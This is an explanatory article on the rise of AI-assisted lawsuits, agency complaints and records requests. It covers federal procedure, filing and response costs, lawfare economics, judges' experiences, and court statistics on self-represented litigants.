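# AI-automated mass filing of lawsuits, agency complaints and records requests

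## What lawsuits, agency complaints and records requests oblige others to do

Courts and public bodies must by rule register, read or answer certain documents from almost anyone who sends them. These documents, called filings, include lawsuits, complaints to regulators, reports of wrongdoing and requests for government records. For most of legal history, the labor of writing filings kept their number down. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce a passable legal document in minutes and at almost no cost. This makes mass filing possible, meaning filings in numbers that one person or group could not have drafted by hand at reasonable cost.

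A filing creates duties for clerks, judges, agency staff and anyone accused in it. These duties vary a good deal by type of filing, and lawsuits impose the heaviest.

### A federal lawsuit from complaint to judgment

Any individual, organization, business or government body may bring a civil suit in a US federal court, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. But the case must raise a question of federal law or the Constitution, involve the US government as a party, or be a dispute over more than $75,000 between residents of different states. A man who finds a stranger's unpaid debt on his credit report, for example, can sue the credit bureau in federal court because a federal statute governs credit reports.

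The man writes a court complaint stating the facts, the legal claim and the remedy he wants. Filing it costs $405, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Fee Schedule*. An increase in the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* raises the total to $411 on December 1, 2026. A plaintiff who cannot pay may ask the court to waive the fee, as outlined in U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*.

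From this point the court's staff have little discretion. Under the federal rules reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, a clerk may not refuse a paper solely because it is in the wrong form. The clerk must also sign, seal and issue any properly completed summons the plaintiff presents.

The plaintiff then has 90 days to deliver the summons and complaint to the bureau, which lawyers call service. Any adult who is not a party to the case may deliver them. If the court has waived the fee and the plaintiff asks, it must order a US marshal or another appointee to do it. The plaintiff can also ask the bureau to waive formal service. A defendant in the United States who declines without good cause must pay for the delivery, and believing that the lawsuit is groundless does not count as good cause.

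Once served, a private defendant generally has 21 days to respond. If it does not, the clerk "must enter the party's default," under a rule quoted in a study of defaults by the Federal Judicial Center (2024), the federal courts' research agency. The plaintiff can then seek a default judgment and may win without a trial.

A bureau that wants to fight can move to dismiss before it answers the allegations. It might argue that the court has no authority over the case, that service was defective, or that the plaintiff has suffered no injury of his own. It might also argue that the complaint fails to state a claim that the law recognizes. On this last ground the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would entitle the plaintiff to anything. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989) that the procedure exists to avoid needless discovery and factfinding.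 (Discovery is the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony between the two sides.)

If the motion fails, the bureau files its answer and the judge sets a schedule for discovery, during which lawyers question witnesses under oath. Either side may ask for summary judgment by arguing that no disputed fact requires a trial and that the law clearly favors its side. The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. If this one goes to trial, the man must show that his account is more likely true than not, and the court enters judgment for one side.

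All of these duties apply before anyone has decided whether the complaint has merit. The purpose of the process is to decide that, and the bureau's lawyers and the judge have to do a fair amount of work first.

### Why courts read self-represented litigants generously

The man may well have no lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of federal court records, traces the right to conduct one's own federal case to the Judiciary Act of 1789. Lawyers call someone who does this a pro se or self-represented litigant. Edlich (2024) uses "unrepresented" instead, citing the argument that "self-represented" implies the person freely chose to go without a lawyer and has a trained lawyer's ability.

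The modern approach to litigants without lawyers comes from a suit by Haines, an inmate in an Illinois prison. Officials had put him in solitary confinement after he struck another prisoner on the head with a shovel. Suing without a lawyer, he alleged that they had denied him due process and that sleeping on a cell floor with only blankets had aggravated an old foot injury and a circulatory ailment. The district court dismissed the suit for failure to state a claim, and the court of appeals affirmed, stressing prison officials' wide discretion in disciplinary matters.

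In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a complaint by a prisoner without a lawyer. The justices held the complaint to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers" and ruled that he should have a chance to offer evidence. They took no view on whether he was right. Edlich pairs this decision with *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007), in which the Court revived a suit over hepatitis C treatment by another prisoner without a lawyer.

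Courts have reason to read complaints by untrained writers generously, because clumsy writing reveals very little about whether their claims have merit. A prisoner with a real injury may plead as badly as one with an invented injury, and a judge who dismissed every badly pleaded complaint would turn both away. But the rule of generous reading shifts work from the person filing to the court, which has to find the claim in the bad pleading. Shah and Levy describe judges who screen these complaints for frivolousness, interpret deficient ones charitably and supply procedural guidance that a lawyer would otherwise give.

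A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make its claim plausible, a stricter test than most state courts apply. A person without a lawyer makes the same certification as an attorney when submitting a paper to the court. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* states that such litigants are responsible for the accuracy of every fact and authority they cite, whatever tool they used, and that errors may bring sanctions as severe as dismissal. When a plaintiff has asked to sue without paying the fee, the U.S. Code requires the court to dismiss the case whenever it finds the suit frivolous, malicious or without a valid legal claim.

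*Haines* also rests on the assumption that an untrained litigant's papers will look untrained. In *Andre v. Warden*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut suspected that an attorney had drafted a petitioner's papers, because they were unusually well written and formatted for someone without a lawyer. The judge ordered the petitioner to state under penalty of perjury who had drafted them. Now that language models are in general use, polish is much weaker evidence of a lawyer's work. A polished complaint may come from a lawyer, a careful layman or a chatbot, and it may still get the generous reading.

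### Agency complaints and tips

An agency complaint is a request for a regulator, ombudsman or similar body to act against someone. Submitting one is usually free, and the sender seldom needs a lawyer. The statute determines what the agency must do in response.

Complaints of workplace discrimination, for example, create a strong duty. When a worker files a sworn charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires the Commission to notify the employer within ten days and to investigate. The employer normally has to state its position in writing and may have to produce documents. The Commission must not make the charge public, which spares the employer some of the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

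Many other agencies can decline to act on a complaint, in which case the person accused may never have to respond. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to take enforcement action over the drugs that states used for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review such refusals.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who believes an organization has mishandled their personal data can complain free of charge to a national data-protection authority. The authority must handle the complaint and investigate it to the extent appropriate. If it fails to do so, or gives the complainant no news for three months, the complainant can sue the authority.

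A tip is a report of suspected wrongdoing, often anonymous, and the sender has no right to a decision. Private individuals cannot file criminal charges in US federal courts; U.S. Courts directs allegations of crime to local police, the FBI or another law enforcement agency. Anyone can send a tip for free, although a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Officials mostly decide which tips to pursue. Child protection is a partial exception, since federal funding law requires states to have procedures for screening reports of abuse and promptly investigating them.

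Most people named in a tip will hear nothing if officials discard it. If officials take it seriously, the accused may first learn of it when an investigator visits, and may never learn who sent it.

### Records requests

A person making a records request asks for documents or personal data and need not accuse anyone. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, almost any person, including a foreigner or a company, can ask a federal agency for records without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Staff have to search for the records, read them and remove whatever the law exempts from release. An ordinary requester pays nothing for the first two hours of searching or the first 100 pages of copies.

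If an agency refuses a records request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can generally go straight to court. A free request can therefore become a federal lawsuit that takes up the time of a judge and government lawyers.

A records request mainly burdens the office that holds the records, though an official whose emails are covered may feel like the target. A business whose confidential information is in the files will usually get notice and a chance to object. The GDPR applies more widely than the American act, because private companies as well as public bodies must answer people who ask for their own data. They must answer within a month, extendable by two more, and normally for free. They may charge or refuse only if they can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

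### Lawfare and the harm that a failed filing can do

Lawfare is the use of legal process to burden or silence a target. A filer with that aim can achieve it even if they lose every case.

Akerman, a US law firm that advises defendants, notes that a defendant must respond even to a frivolous filing to preserve its own claims and defenses. The firm has a commercial interest in stressing this burden, and it concedes that comprehensive data on the effect of litigants who use AI do not yet exist. But the need to respond is hard to dispute, because it follows from the rules on deadlines and default.

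Lawsuits can harm defendants in ways beyond delay and legal fees. The complaint and nearly all later papers in a federal civil case are available through PACER, the courts' online records system, so strangers can read an accusation long before a judge rules on it. In an emergency, a court can issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts up to 14 days, before the defendant has heard of the lawsuit. A defendant may also settle a weak claim because winning would cost more.

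These burdens multiply with the number of filings. If a small company is served with ten complaints in the same week, it has 21 days to respond to each, and the dismissal of nine does not remove the deadline for the tenth. A judge can consolidate related cases or extend deadlines if someone asks. A heavy burden does not prove lawfare, because an honest plaintiff with a serious grievance can impose the same burden. The difference is the plaintiff's purpose, which is rarely clear from the filings.

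### Three patterns of mass filing

Discussions of AI and the courts often conflate three situations: many people each filing once, one person filing many times, and a coordinated campaign against one target.

The best statistics concern many people each filing once. Shah and Levy found that the share of non-prisoner federal civil cases with a self-represented party rose from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, puts the rate of self-represented plaintiffs at 11.33% before generative AI became widespread and 16.94% after. Shah and Levy attribute the effects they observe to the "uncoordinated actions of many individual people." Such a rise can badly strain the courts even if no particular defendant faces an opponent who keeps filing.

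When one person files many times, the same name recurs across cases, or a single case fills with motions. A court may eventually declare the person a vexatious litigant, someone who has repeatedly filed meritless cases, and restrict further filings. National totals are poor evidence of this behavior because they count cases, not the people who file them. One prolific litigant's use of a chatbot also provides little evidence of what the public at large is doing.

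To show that filings were part of a coordinated campaign, an investigator would need signs of common direction, such as shared text, shared funding or instructions from an organizer, as well as a common target. Shah and Levy excluded organized mass litigation from their analysis. In fiscal year 2020, one such event brought 196,000 self-represented filings to the federal district of northern Florida, more than 1,400 times its usual number. It shows that a court can receive organized filings on a very large scale, but it is not evidence of AI-driven lawfare, because it happened before the release of ChatGPT and people who join mass litigation generally want compensation.

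Even a very large increase in filings may have nothing to do with AI. TRAC's *Civil Filings for March 2026* (2026), from a research group that compiles federal court data, reports that habeas corpus cases brought by immigration detainees, which challenge the legality of their detention, had risen 8,527.6% in a year. People in the same legal situation can produce a surge like this without a common organizer, whatever software they use. Press coverage can also confuse AI-written complaints with cases that lack a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) described AI-created litigation as flooding court dockets but cited the 16.8% figure, which measures only how many cases lack a lawyer.

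The possibility of AI-driven lawfare therefore raises several questions, each needing its own evidence. How much time and money does it take to send a filing, and how much does it take to deal with one? How far have filings risen at courts, regulators and records offices, and how much of the increase is due to AI? An AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a browser or email, might become an autonomous filer that chooses targets and submits documents without a person approving each one. How much of that work can current agents do, and where does the law still require a human being or a licensed lawyer? Could courts and agencies stop a campaign before it wore down its target?

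## What a filing costs the sender and the receiver

A man with a stranger's debt on his credit report will sue if his expected award, the amount at stake multiplied by his chance of winning, exceeds the cost of drafting the complaint plus the court fee. Suppose he has a one in five chance of winning $3,000, which makes his expected award $600. If the complaint would take him 15 hours to write and he values his time at $20 an hour, drafting costs him $300. The $405 federal fee brings the total to $705, so he doesn't sue. If a chatbot cuts the writing to three hours, the total falls to $465 and he sues, although his claim is no stronger.

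A harasser, by contrast, files if the burden on his target is worth more to him than the total cost of drafting, the filing fee and any penalty he expects the court to impose. Someone who would pay $500 to make a former business partner spend several thousand dollars on lawyers would sue if the total were $465, but not if it were $705. A harasser cares about his chance of winning mainly because a stronger complaint takes longer to defeat.

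*The New Pro Se* also identifies a possible effect of AI before any lawyer or judge is involved, when a person decides whether to sue over a grievance.

### Who files when legal work gets cheaper

Shah and Levy model the ordinary claimant's choice by adapting the economist Gary Becker's 1965 model of "home production," meaning what households make for themselves but could buy. A person with a possible claim can do nothing, which is worth zero. He can hire a lawyer, which is worth his expected payoff minus the lawyer's price, *p*. Or he can do the legal work himself, which is worth the expected payoff from his own effort minus the cost of that effort. Each extra hour costs him more than the last and adds less to his payoff, so at some point he stops. He files if the better of the two ways of suing is worth at least zero.

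His choice between them depends on how much a lawyer is worth to him, which Shah and Levy call *V*:

*V* = (expected payoff with a lawyer − expected payoff alone) + cost of doing the work alone

He hires the lawyer if *V* is at least as large as *p*. AI makes his own work on the case easier and more productive, and each change reduces *V*. If the total reduction is *a*, people whose *V* was between *p* and *p* + *a* used to hire a lawyer and now do without one. The self-represented share rises by roughly *a* times the density of people whose *V* was close to *p*. A modest improvement in software can therefore have a large effect on one type of case and almost none on another, depending on how many people had a *V* just above *p*.

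These people are switchers, who would have sued anyway, so they don't add to the number of lawsuits. The model also includes entrants, such as the man with the credit report, for whom neither way of suing used to be worthwhile. Some entrants may not have known they had a claim until a chatbot told them.

Lawyers can use the same tools, but in the model they gain less because they were already producing adequate documents. Laypeople gain most where writing is most of the work, such as in consumer credit cases, which often end at or soon after the complaint stage. A chatbot is much less of a substitute for the expert witnesses and prolonged discovery that a patent suit needs.

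The model has no separate term for the court fee, but one is easy to add. It also leaves out harassers, because its payoff includes only what a litigant gets out of the case and places no value on the other side's expenses. If the payoff is instead the value of burdening a target, the same reasoning applies, and cheaper drafting brings in harassers for whom filing was just short of worthwhile. The model can't be used to estimate how many of them there are.

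### The price of 1,000 filings

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. In September 2026, the list price of one leading model was $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. A complaint of 15,000 tokens, or very roughly 11,000 words, costs about $0.30 to generate. Generating 1,000 of them costs about $300, and filing them as separate federal lawsuits costs $405,000.

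A single draft with no research is an unrealistically low estimate. A more generous budget for each complaint might include:

- five full drafts, or 75,000 tokens written, for $1.50
- another 100,000 tokens of notes and reasoning, for $2
- 500,000 tokens of statutes, cases and records for the model to read, for $2

That comes to $5.50 per complaint and $5,500 for the thousand, which is still less than 1.5% of the fees. The fee for one lawsuit would buy 1,350 drafts. A campaign against a single target could cost even less, because its filings would share most of their background material and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens when a model rereads stored text.

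Preparing the same thousand complaints by hand, at 15 hours each, would take one person more than seven years of full-time work. Lawyers billing $300 an hour would charge $4.5 million. That much labor used to rule out mass filing for almost everyone, regardless of court fees.

The fee now matters most for new federal lawsuits, and other filings are much cheaper. Shah and Levy put the median fee in state courts at about half the federal one. A federal habeas corpus petition costs $5, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Fee Schedule*. Once a plaintiff has opened a case, further papers in it are generally free. The fee table of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana includes a $52 charge for filing a document, but only for documents that are not part of a case with a paid filing fee.

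| 1,000 filings sent as | Fees | Total with one draft each | Total with research and redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate federal lawsuits | $405,000 | $405,300 | $410,500 |
| Separate state lawsuits, at half the federal fee | about $200,000 | about $200,000 | about $206,000 |
| Motions in one federal case | $405 | $705 | $5,905 |
| Complaints to an agency that charges nothing | $0 | $300 | $5,500 |

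The third row shows that the federal fee limits how many lawsuits a person can afford but does very little to limit the number of filings in each one, although no judge would allow 1,000 motions in one case. Proposals to raise filing fees would also do very little to limit filings within a case.

At an agency that charges nothing, the main cost is probably the sender's time. If checking each complaint and submitting it through a web form takes ten minutes, a thousand complaints take about 167 hours. At $20 an hour, that time costs about $3,300, eleven times the cost of generating one draft of each complaint. The sender also needs believable facts and, where the agency requires a sworn statement, someone willing to swear to them. A plaintiff who persuades a court to waive the fee is in a similar position, except that the court screens for frivolous claims.

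The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes online guides for immigrants who want a federal court to order a decision on a stalled green card or citizenship application. The guides recommend drafting the petition for free with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot, then paying a lawyer on a freelance website $150 to review it. The court fee brings the total to $555.

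### What defendants pay to respond

A defendant's costs depend mostly on lawyers' hours. Some lawyers told Futurism that large numbers of AI-generated motions had raised their clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. These are anecdotes about severe cases, and no one has surveyed defendants' bills in general. Lawyers at the largest firms have similar complaints. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes ordinary people using chatbots as a new and costly kind of opponent for them.

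Oscar Brownfield, who used AI to help represent himself in an Oklahoma lawsuit against his employer, asked the court to penalize the other side's lawyers for allegedly making false claims. His motion cited cases that did not exist. The defense sought $7,000 for the time and resources it said it had spent reviewing and answering the motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). The magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500 and gave him a warning.

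If Brownfield's motion had run to 15,000 tokens, generating it would have cost about $0.30 at Opus 5.5's list price. The defense claimed a cost of $7,000, more than 23,000 times as much. That ratio leaves out Brownfield's time, and a party asking for money has a reason to name a high figure. But even a tenth of the claim would be more than 2,000 times the cost of generating the text. The fine also left the defense to bear most of the cost it claimed. Futurism reports that courts often order self-represented litigants in such cases to cover the other side's costs, but such an order is worth little against someone with no money.

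A harasser can inflict more expense per dollar by flooding one case than by opening many. Suppose a target pays $3,000 to get a simple lawsuit dismissed. Each new lawsuit costs the harasser a little over $405, so he inflicts about $7 of expense for every dollar he spends. If he instead files dozens of motions in a single case and raises the target's bill to $30,000, he inflicts more than $70 per dollar. But a single judge then sees everything he files and can put a stop to it. Lawsuits spread across several courts cost him more but are harder for any one judge to recognize as a campaign.

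A thousand filings will rarely cost a defendant a thousand times as much as one. Lawyers who have answered one complaint can reuse most of their work on a nearly identical one. This saving mattered more when mass filers had to rely on a template. A language model can give every complaint different facts and legal theories for the same $0.30, so the defense has to read each one to find out whether it contains anything new.

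Defense lawyers can use language models too, which should make some of their work cheaper. But Shah and Levy worry about an arms race in which both sides write more and judges have to read all of it. They found that docket entries per case have risen for litigants with lawyers as well as those without. Federal agencies are frequent defendants in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases. Shah and Levy argue that the cost of suing an agency has fallen while the agency's cost of responding has not, so agencies could build up a backlog they can't clear. They did not measure agencies' costs, and a government lawyer with a good language model might well answer routine petitions faster.

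### What judges say about the extra work

Judge Wilson, who sits in a state court in Washington, told Law360 that she used to see one or two motions from a litigant without a lawyer. She said that now "they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes," and that they do. If each motion takes her half an hour, she needs five hours to handle all 10.

Some of that time goes to reading text that is accurate but irrelevant. Wilson once had to explain to a litigant that a document, which she believes a chatbot wrote, described the law correctly but that none of that law was relevant to the case. When a brief is full of law that doesn't apply, she sometimes can't tell what the person is asking for. She would rather have two or three pages saying who the person is, what they want and why she should grant it.

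Renée Marie Bumb, the chief federal judge in New Jersey, told Law360 that AI had contributed to the growing number of filings in her district. She finds that they often contain sophisticated arguments and too many claims but don't address basic questions, such as whether the deadline for suing has passed. Her court has not gained judges or staff to handle them. Courts also have to deal with false citations, some of them from lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a federal judge in Texas, who wrote in an order sanctioning an attorney that her busy court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations."

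Other judges told Law360 that AI has made part of their work easier. James Boasberg, the chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., has not noticed a significant rise in self-represented litigants on his docket. He finds their papers somewhat more coherent than before, though also longer and at times more convoluted. The only invented citations he has seen came from attorneys. Wendy Beetlestone, the chief federal judge in eastern Pennsylvania, says that litigants sometimes file AI-written replies to motions to dismiss that give her reasons to dismiss their case, because they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

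Jennifer Gundlach, a law professor at Hofstra University, argues that a typed complaint with a clear account of the facts helps both the judge and the opposing lawyers, especially compared with a handwritten court form. This seems right for a single document, but AI can make each page faster to read and still increase a judge's total work by adding enough pages. The judges' accounts differ partly because their dockets differ, and none of them has published a record of hours spent.

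### Donald Sauve's two lawsuits

Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old from Minnesota, sued twice in federal court over much the same grievance, once by hand and once with chatbots. The New York Times reported his case, and The Decoder and Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* retell it.

After a divorce, Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge. He wrote the first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000 in damages. The court dismissed it within a month because it had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

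Three months later Sauve sued again, this time with help from ChatGPT and Claude. The new complaint was neatly typed, and he filed 50 further papers with it, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that he believed supported him. Court staff had to read each paper, caption it and enter it in the public docket. Patrick J. Schiltz, the chief judge of the district, dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. He wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and leave it to find the claims. He ordered that any future filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice."

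The chatbots made Sauve's papers look better and let him file more of them, but he lost both times. Even if all 51 papers in the second suit had been 15,000 tokens long, generating them would have cost about $15 at Opus 5.5's list price. The court's burden included the clerks' work on those papers and the time Schiltz and his staff spent writing 14 pages.

Schiltz told the Times that the trend is "an existential threat to the federal courts." Sauve filed many times, but neither account gives any sign that he meant to harass anyone. He was living in his car when the Times spoke to him, and he said he planned to use AI to produce filings fit for the Supreme Court. Someone who sincerely believes in a hopeless claim may be harder to deter than someone filing to harass.

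### Why delay grows steeply near full capacity

Shah and Levy compare the courts to Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine. In February 2023 it received five times its usual number of submissions, a surge its editor blamed on language models, and temporarily stopped accepting them. A magazine can also hire more editors, but federal courts can't simply stop accepting cases, and only Congress can create new judgeships. Shah and Levy add that the federal judiciary's guidance prohibits judges from using AI to draft opinions. Some courts are experimenting with AI for debt collection cases and tedious tasks, according to Law360, but judges and staff there say it can't replace human judgment.

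When capacity is fixed, delay does not rise in proportion to the workload. The following illustration uses invented numbers and the standard formula for a simple queue, in which papers arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go to one judge in order of arrival. The average time from filing to decision is then:

average time = 1 ÷ (papers the judge can decide per month − papers that arrive per month)

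Suppose a judge can decide 20 motions a month.

| Motions arriving per month | Load | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | one week |
| 18 | 90% | two weeks |
| 19 | 95% | one month |
| 19.8 | 99% | five months |

Three more motions a month, an increase of 19%, raise the load from 80% to 95% and quadruple the average wait. At 100% or above, the line grows for as long as the motions keep coming.

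The judge needs spare time to recover from busy periods. Suppose one litigant sends ten motions in 20 minutes, as in Wilson's court. At 80% load, the judge has time for four extra motions a month and clears the ten in about two and a half months. At 95%, she has time for only one extra a month and needs ten months, and every other litigant in line waits longer too. She can't use idle time from earlier in the year to catch up.

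Real courts can limit this delay by deciding urgent matters first, dismissing weak cases quickly and handling similar motions together. Many cases also spend most of their time waiting for the parties. Shah and Levy found that the durations of self-represented federal cases have not changed, even though the cases now contain more papers. But Shah has warned, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that courts unable to manage the increase "will basically have to grind to a halt." The finding and the warning are compatible if courts still have some spare capacity. In the illustration, delay stays modest for a long time and then rises very quickly, so a stable average today is weak evidence of how another 20% would affect delay.

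The burden on courts also depends on where the filings land. Federal district courts receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, or roughly 3,200 for each of the 94 districts. A thousand extra lawsuits spread evenly would add about 11 per district, a negligible increase. If all of them reached one average district in a single year, its caseload would rise by almost a third. A court at 80% load would then be at about 105%, assuming the new cases took as much work as the old ones. Meritless cases usually take less, so the true figure would probably be lower.

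The 21-day deadline leaves defendants less room than judges to let work pile up. A company whose lawyers can't keep up with a burst of lawsuits has to pay for more hours or ask for more time.

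## The rise in federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer

From fiscal year 2005 to 2022, US federal courts received an average of 23,210 self-represented civil cases a year, not counting petitions from prisoners. In fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, they received 41,490. Both figures come from Shah and Levy, whose study covers more than 4.5 million cases and 46 million docket entries. (A docket entry is one item in a court's register of a case, such as a motion, a response or an order.)

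Shah and Levy took their counts from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' annual table of filings in each district and the Federal Judicial Center's database, which records each case's type, dates and outcome. The shares differ between the two sources, but both rise steeply after 2023.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases (annual table) | Share of all cases (database) |
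|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% | about 14% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The database shares are probably higher because Shah and Levy removed product-liability suits that courts had gathered before a single judge, and most plaintiffs in those suits have lawyers. In fiscal 2023 the number of self-represented cases was already 18% above average, but their share in the annual table stayed flat because courts also received unusually many cases with lawyers.

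*The New Pro Se* finds much the same rise in the same database, counting only plaintiffs. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the self-represented share of plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Since then it has grown by about three points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

Outside northern Florida, self-represented non-prisoner cases rose by 32% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, although the unadjusted official totals show a 24% fall. U.S. Courts' *Table C-13* (2025) lists 54,675 such cases for fiscal 2024, and the next year's table lists 41,788. Northern Florida, the district with the mass litigation that Shah and Levy exclude, accounted for 23,197 of the 2024 cases but only 298 of the 2025 cases.

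### Plaintiffs with simple cases

Plaintiffs without lawyers account for almost all of the growth. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, is one of the new plaintiffs. He believed that four universities had rejected his son because the family is Asian American. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, but none would take the cases. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI and filed them in early 2025. Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

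Zhong would probably not have sued without a chatbot, which makes him an "entrant" in Shah and Levy's model. Shah and Levy can't tell how many of the other self-represented litigants are entrants and how many would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Cases with lawyers did not decline, which suggests that most are entrants. But lawyers could have lost clients to chatbots without a decline in cases if other people hired them. Self-represented cases made up 59% of the growth in civil filings between the long-run average and fiscal 2025.

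After 2022 the self-represented share also rose sharply in "simple" types of case but barely moved in "complex" ones. Shah and Levy had no direct measure of how hard a case is for a layperson, so they used the share of people who represented themselves in each type before 2022. They ranked 86 types of case by this share and divided them into two groups, each with about half of all cases. The simple group includes general civil rights suits (51% self-represented before 2022), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The complex group includes patents (3%), product liability (4%) and insurance (5%).

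Racketeering and antitrust suits count as simple because many people already brought them without a lawyer, though few lawyers would consider them simple. Consumer credit cases (9.2%) fall just above the cutoff and count as simple, while naturalization cases (9.0%) fall just below it and count as complex. Shah and Levy tried several other cutoffs and found a similar gap each time.

Court forms may also help explain the difference. If a form can capture most of what a complaint needs, a chatbot should be able to write that complaint too. Shah and Levy class about 63% of the simple cases as "standardized," meaning new disputes of a type for which the federal courts publish a fill-in complaint for people without lawyers. They class none of the complex cases this way, but that is partly because of how they sorted the cases. The courts also publish forms for wage claims and Social Security cases,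 both of which are in the complex group, and Shah and Levy count Social Security cases as reviews of an agency's decision rather than new disputes.

### More docket entries in each case

Before ChatGPT, self-represented cases averaged 16.9 docket entries in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3, an increase of 38%. The average for cases with lawyers rose less, from 18.2 to 22.5, so self-represented cases now have slightly more entries.

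The total number of docket entries from self-represented cases in an average court rose by 158%. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases must have risen by about 87% (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). Shah and Levy had complete docket data for 54 of the 94 districts, and those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented non-prisoner cases.

The average number of entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in the simple group, but only from 19.0 to 19.2 in the complex group. Most of the increase came in 2025, later than the rise in the number of cases. Shah and Levy attribute the delay to the time people took to adopt the technology.

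Docket entries are a crude measure of work because an entry can be a one-line scheduling notice or a 200-page motion, and the count also includes the judge's orders and the opponent's replies. The figures show more activity in each case, but they don't measure how many extra hours a judge spends on it.

### Correcting for cases that have not finished

Many recent lawsuits are still open, which makes them hard to compare with older ones. Shah and Levy give an example in which half of all cases take six months and half take 18. Cases filed years ago have all ended, and they took a year on average. Of the cases filed nine months ago, only the six-month ones have ended, so the average appears to be six months, which could be mistaken for evidence that courts had become twice as fast.

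To avoid this error, Shah and Levy chose a window of 180 days and dropped every case filed less than 180 days before their data ended on December 31, 2025. They then calculated:

share resolved = cases that ended within 180 days of filing ÷ all cases filed at least 180 days before the data ended

When every case is given the same time to finish, self-represented cases filed from fiscal 2023 to 2025 ended at the same pace as those filed from fiscal 2015 to 2019. Measuring over 90 or 365 days gave the same general result. Cases took longer to resolve during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pace recovered after mid-2021.

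Outcomes changed only a little among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

This is surprising, because easier filing should attract people whose claims weren't worth the trouble before, and those claims should be weaker on average. One possible explanation is that the work of drafting used to deter people with good claims about as often as people with bad ones. Another is that the six-month window misses a change because it leaves out longer cases. A weak claim that produces many motions could easily last more than six months.

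The number of settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the plaintiffs presumably had good claims and got money they would not otherwise have received. Others may have had weak claims that defendants paid to end, and the database doesn't distinguish the two.

### Testing complaints for AI-written text

A rise in self-representation after ChatGPT's release could have other causes, so Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they picked random days, then random civil cases from those days, until they had 200 usable complaints. They removed the header that the court's system adds to each document and ran the rest through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. They counted any probability above zero as a hit.

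Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The last figure is 36 complaints out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. Even 13% is far above the rate before 2023.

But the test doesn't show how many self-represented litigants use AI, or whether they use it more than lawyers do, because Shah and Levy did not report the two groups separately. The sample included complaints from both groups but leaned toward the lawyers'. It came from CourtListener's RECAP archive, which holds documents that users of a browser extension have bought from the courts' records system. Those users are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and legal researchers. Shah and Levy point out that if self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, 18% understates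 its use across all federal complaints.

### A thousand petitions in Vermont

Vermont's federal court received about 45 self-represented non-prisoner cases a year before 2022. It received 307 in fiscal 2023, 1,121 in fiscal 2024 and 1,018 in fiscal 2025. At the peak, more than four in five of its non-prisoner civil cases had a self-represented party.

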